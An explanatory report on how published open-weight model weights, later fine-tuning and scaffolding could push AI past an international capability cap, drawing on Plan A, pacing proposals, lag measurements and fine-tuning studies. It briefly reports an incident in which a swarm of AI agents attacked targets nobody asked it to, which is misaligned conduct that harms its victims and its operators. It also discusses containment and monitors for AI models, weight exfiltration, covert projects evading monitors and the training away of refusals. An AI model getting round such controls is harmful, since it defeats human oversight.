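# Open-weight AI models and the enforcement of a capability cap

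## What is a capability cap, and why might published weights threaten it?

A capability cap is a rule that no artificial intelligence (AI) system may exceed a set level of ability, called the ceiling. Research groups proposed several such rules in 2025 and 2026, usually as part of an agreement between the United States and China. The aim is to give researchers years to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Most of these plans rely on controlling the chips companies use to train large models. But many developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a model that is below the ceiling at release may exceed it after other people have worked on it for a year.

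### Weights, training and use

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as a sequence of short pieces, called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Those probabilities depend on numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The program that does the arithmetic is short and often public. Nearly everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can run the model and alter it.

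Training sets a model's weights. The largest stage is usually pretraining, in which the computer starts with random weights and predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text. After each batch, it adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and commonly estimate the total as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which requires thousands of specialised chips running for weeks.

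Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process makes whatever led to success more likely. Post-training turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, works through problems and refuses certain requests.

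Inference means running the finished model, with its weights fixed. Each token takes roughly two FLOP per weight. A thousand-token answer from the model above takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, roughly thirty billion times less than its pretraining. This is why many people who could never train such a model can run one.

A company that keeps its weights private sells access through its own servers, where it can watch for abuse, change the model or withdraw it. It loses most of this control if it publishes the weights. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that developers can patch a closed model when someone finds a way around its safeguards, but have very little control over how people use open ones. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it unobserved and train away its refusals. They can fine-tune it on their own data, train another model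 on its outputs (distillation), or combine its weights with those of a related model (merging). They can also build a scaffold around it, which is software that gives the model tools, memory or copies of itself to work with. Because they can pass the model on to others, a developer who regrets a release can take down the download page but can't remove the copies people already have.

Supporters of open release see much of this as its purpose. In July 2026, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed a letter defending open weights, arguing that a broad community can examine such models, find their flaws and improve them over time (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Those improvements are a problem for anyone enforcing a capability cap, because they could push a model above it.

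### Two ways to express a cap

Governments would have to state a cap in terms that an inspector can check. One option is tested ability: a model breaks the rule if it scores above an agreed mark. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest measuring AI progress with a unified score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes from many separate benchmarks. They would add some private tests, so that companies find the score harder to game. (They would use the score to adjust limits on computing power, so in their scheme it supports another rule and does not serve as the cap itself.)

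Tests measure the capabilities that the cap limits, but a full test requires a finished model, so a developer may have built a forbidden system before anyone learns that it is forbidden. A score also reflects only what one group of testers got out of the model with the prompts and tools they had, and others may get more. For open-weight models, the score applies only to the weights as published, and people go on to make many modified versions.

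The other option is to use training compute as a stand-in for capability. For any given set of methods, models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and chips are physical objects that an authority can count. The authority can therefore set a threshold, measured in total training FLOP, above which it bans a run or requires approval, and it can apply the threshold before the run starts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Under this draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training, while people could keep using current AI applications.

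Compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability because the same amount of compute produces more capable AI over time. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, points out that chips and algorithms improve every year, so an AI that needs a data centre the size of a city today may later need only university hardware. A compute threshold that corresponds to expert-level ability one year will allow more capable AI a few years later, unless somebody keeps lowering it.

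### Plan A: a long stop at the level of top experts

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, the most detailed proposal for a ceiling near human level. The group's *AI 2040* lays out the plan as a year-by-year story, and its six authors call it primarily a recommendation, not a prediction. They put the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with Kokotajlo.

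In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They trace the world's existing AI chips, take joint control of the supply of new ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. In the early 2030s companies resume training more capable models, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. The ceiling stops moving in the mid-2030s, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates in its announcement that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

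The cap is set at "top-expert-dominating AI", which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, describes as AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. "Human level" understates this, since Kokotajlo imagines such systems thinking a hundred times faster than people, in populations of a billion or more. The cap limits how able the AI is and leaves its speed and numbers to other rules. Some readers think this distinction will not hold, including one commenter under Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, who argues that millions of systems at that level would produce superintelligence within a few years, regardless of regulation.

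Alexander explains that development would stop at this level because the safety case there depends mainly on containment. The AIs work inside guarded data centres, other AIs monitor them, and the connections are so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. Nobody expects those measures to hold a superintelligence, but with enough care they might hold AIs at the level of top human geniuses, which would work on alignment during the stop. Near-ceiling weights on a public website would be outside those data centres, and Plan A advises against publishing frontier weights.

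The accounts differ on how long the stop lasts. The scenario has about five years between the halt and 2040, while Alexander writes of roughly ten. Rodriguez and Cox report that the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. But Alexander lists the collapse of the agreement, hidden chips and steadily improving technology as reasons to finish within a decade or two.

Published weights could make hidden chips more useful to a covert project, meaning a hidden effort to build AI beyond the cap. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and expects that a covert project would need more than a decade with the rest. A commenter under Mowshowitz's post, who writes as one of the modelling team, puts the chance that such a project reaches the top-expert level undetected before 2040 at around 10%. This is partly because the project would struggle to use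 the legal top-expert AIs for its research while monitors watch how people use them. Those monitors could not see a downloaded copy running on hidden chips. The 10% estimate therefore applies if the weights of models near the cap stay private, and the chance would presumably be higher if they were published.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would set a much lower ceiling, since it halts dangerous advances while preserving the AI that people already use. If the cap were close to the present frontier, the best models already published would immediately be near the ceiling, and nobody would have had a chance to decide how far below it they should be.

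### The milder proposals to "pace" AI

Most of the political effort of 2026 went into a looser proposal than a capability cap. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of a few paragraphs that set no ceiling on capability. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI that helps to build AI. They worried that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress would then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Willison counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signatories wanted the option of slowing down later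 and did not call for a slowdown now.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI's contribution to building the next generation of models had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company with employee-like access, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

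*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sketches legislation that includes a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later models. Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible.

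Lifland and his Plan A co-authors disagree with him about the pause and doubt that the waiting period would buy enough time. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate from there. By his group's modelling, a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay top-expert-dominating AI by a median of about three and a half to five months. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), by two of his co-authors, proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. It estimates that a 15% limit would delay the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. These estimates come from the group's own model, and Lifland says the waiting-period figures are highly uncertain.

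A pacing rule limits the speed of AI development, so outsiders who improve a released open-weight model shorten the delay by some weeks or months but leave the rest intact. A capability cap sets a limit that nobody may exceed, so a single breach defeats it. Pacing also depends on tools that work inside companies, and an evaluator based at Anthropic cannot see what a stranger does with downloaded weights.

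### The margin and the gain

The threat to a cap can be put as a short argument.

1. Governments forbid anyone to build or run an AI system whose ability exceeds a ceiling, *C*.
2. A developer trains a permitted model whose ability falls short of *C* by a margin, *m*, and publishes the weights.
3. Nobody can recall the weights.
4. People who hold the weights add ability to the model. Call the largest gain that any one of them achieves *g*.
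5. If *g* is greater than *m*, someone has a system above *C*, and the cap has failed.

The *g* in this argument is a maximum, so it doesn't matter if ten thousand hobbyists add almost nothing or make their copies worse, as long as one competent group adds enough.

Ability has no natural unit, so it helps to make the comparison in terms of compute. Researchers sometimes express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. As an invented example, suppose a model at the ceiling would need five times the training compute used for the released model, so the margin is a factor of five. One group has a fine-tuning method with a compute-equivalent gain of three and a scaffold with a gain of two. If the effects multiply, the combined gain is six and the model exceeds the cap. If they overlap because both repair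 the same weakness, the combined gain might be only four, which keeps the model under the cap. Neither technique need involve close to a fivefold increase in actual training, so there is reason to doubt that a compute threshold would detect the breach.

Some of the premises concern policy. Governments choose where to set the cap, whether it also covers modified copies, and whether a developer may publish a model just below it. They could require a wide margin between the cap and any published model, or forbid release above some lower level. But regulators can set the margin only as accurately as they can test models. If testers underestimate a model's capabilities, the true margin is smaller than the official one by the amount of the underestimate.

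Most of the argument depends on the size of the gain, which is an empirical question. It depends partly on how much outsiders can add with the money, data and chips they have. The gain might shrink as models improve, because the developer has already used the obvious tricks, or it might grow, because more capable models respond better to further work. Developers might also reduce it if they could make weights tamper-resistant, so that later training could add a blocked ability only at high cost. The claim that nobody can recall the weights is also empirical, but hardly anyone disputes it. Files can be copied perfectly and cheaply, and a government that seized a thousand copies could not know whether others remained.

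While Plan A's ceiling is rising, a model released in 2031 falls further below it each year, so its margin widens. Once the ceiling stops rising, the margin stops widening, but the gain can keep growing because people find better methods and keep the old ones. Plan A may even speed this growth, because it requires companies to publish how they train their models, and holders of open weights can read those publications too. The danger from a given release is therefore greatest during the long stop, which is the period the cap is meant to protect.

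The threat to a cap is separate from the more familiar worry about misuse. Much of the dispute over open weights in the summer of 2026 concerned people who might use an existing model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model well below the cap can help someone make a pathogen without any gain in capability, and the remedy is to keep particular kinds of knowledge out of the model or to prepare defences against their use. A cap is broken when someone improves a model beyond it, even if the improved system harms nobody for years.

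Two cases are hard to classify. Training away a model's refusals teaches it nothing new, but it can look like a capability gain if the official testers measured the model with its refusals in place, so they should test it without them. The harder case is a model just below the cap that is also an excellent AI researcher. A covert project could leave the weights unchanged and use thousands of copies to design a successor, which might exceed the cap even though the released model stays below it.

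## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models, and would a cap close the gap?

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available model on a broad index of ability, and closer to six months behind on tests of cyberattack skill. A cap could narrow these gaps a great deal, because the leading companies would have to stop at the ceiling while others caught up. If open-weight developers then released models at the ceiling, there would be no margin left, and any capability gained after release would break the cap.

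### Measuring the lag

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for comparing models from different years. For each major open-weight model, Raschka measured the time between the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by then, with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, a level that a proprietary model had first reached 177 days earlier.

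Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day and drops when someone releases a better open-weight model, so the result depends heavily on the date of measurement. When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched on 23 October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. No open-weight model had come so close to the top before. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models. Newer American models probably account for most of the change, though Raschka points out that the tests behind the Intelligence Index differ between versions.

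*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures the gap in hacking ability alone. It compares models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older. AISI also tested the models on longer attacks against simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 sequential steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

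*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as high on the cyber version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

### Why the estimates differ

The size of the gap depends partly on which ability is measured. Open-weight models can be close behind the frontier in general ability but further behind in hacking, and developers sometimes widen that difference on purpose. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing it. The best open model overall is therefore not necessarily the best at cyberattacks.

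Timing matters too. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. The open models in its July comparison matched closed models from before those jumps, and AISI warned that the result could not predict whether later open models would repeat them. One of them soon did, at least in part. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, the ability for which Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview five months earlier. (They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.)

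Public tests probably understate how far open models lag. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train for a public test, or its answers can leak into their training data. If private tests are the better guide, Raschka's estimate of three months is too short. AISI's method may overstate the lag, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, but a long run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it was compared to, so an attacker with a fixed budget could run GLM-5.2 for longer.

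Estimates of the lag also depend on the period measured and on which models count as followers. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models trailed the frontier on its general index by about three months in October 2025 and by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American, so the two gaps are different, though writers often treat them as the same.

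All of these figures are less precise than they look. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2. Their uncertainty ranges, 148 to 159 and 155 to 166, overlap.

### Months are a poor unit for a margin

A cap limits ability, so the gap that matters is the gap in ability. The same lag in months can mean very different gaps in ability, depending on how fast the frontier is moving. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's ECI in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 8 points higher eight and a half months later, in April 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by 11 November, another 16 points in under seven months. If the scale has stayed steady, the frontier is now moving more than twice as fast, and an open model three months behind today is further behind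 in ability than one three months behind a year ago.

These comparisons also leave out the models that companies keep to themselves. They all measure the gap from the date a closed model becomes available to customers or testers, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that internal models are far ahead of open ones, especially at AI research, and that the gap is probably widening. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, and so has an interest in this conclusion. But the reasoning is plausible, because a company whose best model speeds up its own research gets a benefit that followers with weaker models and fewer chips do not. The acceleration on Epoch AI's index is also consistent with this argument.

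The effect of a cap depends on where governments set the ceiling. Suppose a company uses its best model internally for three months before selling access, and the ceiling is set at that model's level. An open model three months behind the public frontier is then six months behind the ceiling. If the ceiling is above every existing model, as it would be under Plan A, all developers can keep improving their models, and the lag when the leaders reach the ceiling could be quite different from today's.

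### If the frontier stops

If open-weight models improve at the same speed as frontier models, they stay the same number of months behind. If a cap stops frontier models from improving, open-weight models can catch up. A lag of *L* months then closes in *L*/*r* months, where *r* is the speed of open-weight progress as a fraction of the speed at which frontier models made their last *L* months of progress.

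| Followers' speed, compared with the leaders' before the stop | Time to close a 3-month lag | Time to close a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 months | 7 months |
| Half | 6 months | 14 months |
| A quarter | 12 months | 28 months |
| A tenth | 30 months | 70 months |

The stop in Plan A lasts between five and ten years. Followers would take even five years to close a seven-month lag only if they slowed to about 12% of the leaders' former speed, and a three-month lag only if they slowed to 5%. So it matters little which of the current estimates is right. Even if the lag is doubled or tripled to allow for private models, followers would close it during the stop unless they slowed drastically.

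A cap would make the lag less useful as a safety measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that the closed frontier has been about six months ahead for several years and will probably stay there, which would give aligned closed models time to warn people and prepare before a dangerous ability reaches open models. That works if the frontier keeps advancing. Under a fixed cap, a six-month lag would provide that time only once, because open models would then catch up and the lead would end.

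The weak point in this arithmetic is its assumption that followers have enough chips to reach the ceiling. If the final step took a larger training run than their chips could handle or an agreement allowed, *r* would be close to zero until somebody found a method that needed less compute. danielms similarly argues that laboratories outside the frontier lack the compute to turn open models into self-improving ones.

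Methods that need less computing power do tend to appear, though. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. This pattern may not hold for AI at the level of top experts, which may need far larger models. But if it held even roughly, a five-year stop would be long enough for ability at the level of the cap to reach ordinary hardware.

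### How much of the followers' speed is borrowed?

The current gap may be a poor guide to how quickly followers would catch up under a cap, because they keep up partly by drawing on the leader's work. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, say that the current gap matters less than the gap there would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips, espionage, training environments bought from American suppliers, and the use of American models in research. They single out distillation from American models because it plausibly contributes a lot and is relatively fixable.

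Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of Chinese open models' capability is derived from American models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation gives Chinese developers faster and larger gains than they would make alone, and that once one developer has made those gains, others can distil from its model. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, but analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) say it isn't the only explanation for their progress. *America First*, a Substack essay, says that Kimi K3 certainly borrowed something from American models, but also that Chinese laboratories have invented techniques that American ones now use. It concludes that slowing American AI would probably slow open models elsewhere too.

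The autumn of 2026 was a rough test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. American companies tightened their defences against it, and for more than two months no Chinese developer released a notable flagship. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, took as the clearest counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. But as Maier explains, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as Kimi K3, released in July, and mainly added much more reinforcement learning. Its release is therefore weak evidence that Moonshot could train its next base model at the old pace without outputs from American models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months under export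 controls and the crackdown on distillation.

If the sceptics are right that followers get most of their speed from copying the leaders, then when a country slows down without a treaty, which is the case tilmanr and Schaeffer have in mind, the followers will slow too because they have less to copy. Under a fixed cap, however, followers can keep copying the capped models if companies sell access to them. Copying would take them up to the cap but help them little beyond it. Their dependence on the leaders is therefore a reason to doubt that they would exceed the cap on their own, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they would reach it. To keep them from reaching it, the leaders would have to withhold their best models' outputs as well as the weights, which would be a large sacrifice if those models are doing most of the economy's white-collar work.

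The leaders also have an advantage in compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute. Other estimates are nearer seven, including Dan Wang's in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* and the ratio implied by Bogaart and colleagues' shares of world compute (72% against about 10%). A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, so Parrack estimates that the American laboratory is about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. The United States could then give up some of its lead to work on safety and still match China's speed with a fraction of its own chips.

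Applying the table above to a follower 1.9 times slower gives about six months to close a three-month lag and about thirteen to close a seven-month lag. The record so far suggests that having less compute alone slows followers even less than this. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined, yet Zhipu's GLM models trail by only four to seven months on cyber. Kimi K2.5 came within two ECI points of GPT-5 less than six months after it, with about an eleventh of the training compute by Epoch AI's estimates, though the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

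Parrack's argument is about pacing, under which the leader can speed up again if a rival gets close. Under a cap, the United States could not respond this way however many chips it had, so its lead in capability would disappear once others reached the cap. It would still have, by Parrack's estimate, at least nine times as many AI workers, including those defending against attacks. Parrack also says the lead is illusory if other states can distil the models or steal the weights, and they would need to do neither if the weights were published.

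### Who still publishes

A developer that reaches the ceiling threatens the cap in the way described here only if it then publishes the weights. The strongest open-weight models come mainly from China. In September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December gave the United States a model near the top.

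The three leading American companies keep their best models private. Anthropic had published no weights at all by July 2026, as Mike Masnick noted in Techdirt's *open weights* pages. Google and OpenAI publish weaker models alongside the ones they sell. In August 2025, OpenAI released the open gpt-oss-120b and, two days later, the closed GPT-5. In Epoch AI's data, gpt-oss-120b scored 141 and GPT-5 scored 150. OpenAI in effect chose to keep its open model nine points behind its closed one, and a regulator might one day require a similar gap.

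Other companies have started keeping the weights of their top models private. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier when Meta published it in 2024, by Raschka's count, but Meta offered its Muse Spark model of April 2026 only through its own servers. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without publishing the weights, Bloomberg reported. It had already done the same with Qwen3-Max in September 2025, while publishing smaller models in the same family.

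If Moonshot and Z.ai did the same, the measured lag of open-weight models would jump, even if both companies kept improving their private models at the same pace. Governments planning a cap could easily mistake the larger lag for a lasting technical lead. But the companies could reverse their decision, and a single developer that reached the ceiling and published its weights would close the gap.

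## How much can further training add to a released model?

How much outsiders can improve a released model by training it further depends largely on how thoroughly its developer trained it. In January 2025, an academic team nearly doubled an open-weight model's score on a mathematics competition with 26 minutes of training on 16 chips. Seven months later, OpenAI applied its best internal methods to its own open-weight model, which it had already trained heavily, and barely improved the model's hacking ability. Developers of models near the capability cap will probably have trained them heavily too. But people keep finding new methods, and in 2026 further training of published models still brought large gains in programming and on some research problems.

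### What the methods do and what they cost

Supervised fine-tuning works like pretraining on a much smaller scale. An engineer collects examples, each usually a question with a worked answer, and the computer adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the answers better. It usually goes through the set several times. Each token takes the same six FLOP per weight as in pretraining, so the compute needed, as a fraction of pretraining compute, is the number of tokens processed in fine-tuning divided by the number processed in pretraining.

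Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, because the computer must store several extra numbers for each weight. Adapters avoid most of this memory use. The engineer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones alongside them. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a large table of weights *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two long, thin tables and only they change. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a "rank" of 32, *B* is 4,096 by 32 and *A* is 32 by 4,096, so together they hold about 262,000 weights, or 1.6% as many. The computer still has to run the whole frozen model, so the arithmetic falls by only about a third. The finished adapter is a small file that people can share separately from the model.

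Reinforcement learning suits tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, say eight, and the program scores each correct attempt 1 and each wrong one 0. A widely used algorithm called GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, they score the same and the model learns nothing, so this kind of training can't make use of a problem that the model never solves.

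The table gives rough estimates of the compute needed to further train the model from the first section, which has 100 billion weights and was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning takes about two FLOP per weight to generate each token and another six to train on it. The estimates assume that each attempt or example is 10,000 tokens long.

| Further training | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
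|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, five passes | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0005% |
| The same with an adapter | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0003% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 million attempts | 8 × 10²¹ | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning, 100 million attempts | 8 × 10²³ | 13% |
| More pretraining on 500 billion tokens | 3 × 10²³ | 5% |

Chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it, so reinforcement learning, which involves generating text, takes up a larger share of chip time than of arithmetic operations. Even so, a group with a thousandth of the developer's computing power could run most of the useful experiments.

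### A lightly trained model and a heavily trained one

In *s1*, an academic team (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the simplest way to make an ordinary model reason at length. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning on each. They kept 1,000 questions that were hard, varied and cleanly written, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, on these examples. Its score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50%. The score reached 56.7% when they also made the model continue by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop reasoning early. On doctoral-level science questions, its score rose from 49% to 59.6%. OpenAI's closed o1-preview, the first model of its kind, scored 44.6% on the mathematics and 73.3% on the science.

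The fine-tuning took about seven chip-hours, or at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Alibaba has said it pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this model. The fine-tuning therefore used less than a hundred-thousandth as much compute as the pretraining.

A thousand examples can't have taught the model much mathematics, especially as the team's automatic grader found only 53.6% of the solutions correct. More likely the examples taught it to work through a problem slowly and check itself, using mathematics it already knew. The choice of examples still mattered. Sets of 1,000 chosen at random, or only for length or variety, gave scores around 30% lower on AIME, while training on all 59,000 gave little more than the chosen thousand. (The reasoning came from a stronger model, so part of the gain may be copied ability, which the next section takes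 up.)

OpenAI had already put gpt-oss-120b through extensive reinforcement learning, including training to use tools, when it prepared to publish the model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. They assumed an attacker with a chip budget of at least $1 million, and used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system.

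OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two versions of gpt-oss that the company trained further, and concludes that neither reached the level it calls "High" risk. OpenAI trained the first version on 264 hacking challenges. Its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and it solved nothing in simulated company networks without hints. None of the other methods OpenAI tried, including supervised fine-tuning and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, added more than four percentage points. The second version, trained in biology with a web browser, improved much more, but much of that improvement came from the browser and from the model no longer refusing to answer. It scored below OpenAI's closed o3 model on all but one of the company's internal biology tests, though it was about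 level with o3 on average in four outside tests.

Wallace and colleagues found that most of the hacking failures had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. The researchers were not surprised that more hacking practice did little, because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on these general skills. This is good evidence that the gain from further training shrinks once a developer has done its own post-training well. OpenAI has said that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours, which is about $4 million at $2 an hour. Even the smallest seven-figure budget for further training would be roughly a quarter of that, which also makes this a demanding test.

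However, there are reasons to discount the result. OpenAI wanted to publish the model, and its researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small and their software tools simple. They also left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change this. For a capability cap, this omission matters more than the results for biology or hacking.

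### What outsiders added in 2026

Five months after OpenAI's test, researchers from Stanford, Nvidia and elsewhere got much more out of the same model by training it on one problem at a time. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) describes the method. The model, gpt-oss-120b, makes 512 attempts at an open problem, a program scores each attempt, and reinforcement learning updates a rank-32 adapter. The next 512 attempts start from some of the best solutions so far. After 50 rounds the researchers keep only the best solution, so the quality of the average attempt doesn't matter. Each problem cost about $500, roughly 1/8,000 of the estimate above for training the model.

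The untrained model also made the same total number of attempts, 25,600, as a control to separate the effect of training from that of trying many times. Lower figures are better in every row.

| Problem | Best human result | Untrained model, best of 25,600 | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (upper bound) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (upper bound) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
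| Program for A100 chips (microseconds) | 4,531 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| Program for H100 chips (microseconds) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |

On the first problem, the model had already beaten the record set by AlphaEvolve, Google's search system built on closed Gemini models, before the further training. On the chip programs, it lost badly to human experts before the training and beat them all afterward. In a second chip-programming contest, though, the trained model was no better than the best human, and on a second autocorrelation inequality it fell just short of AlphaEvolve. But even Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with only 8 billion weights, beat the first version of AlphaEvolve on both inequalities when the group trained it the same way.

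These runs would barely raise a model's score on a general test of ability, because the researchers built each adapter to solve only one problem. The method also works only on problems with a score that can rise gradually, which excludes much of what experts do. But a covert project would have specific problems to solve, and writing faster programs for AI chips would be a high priority. At $500 each, running the method on a thousand such problems would cost half a million dollars.

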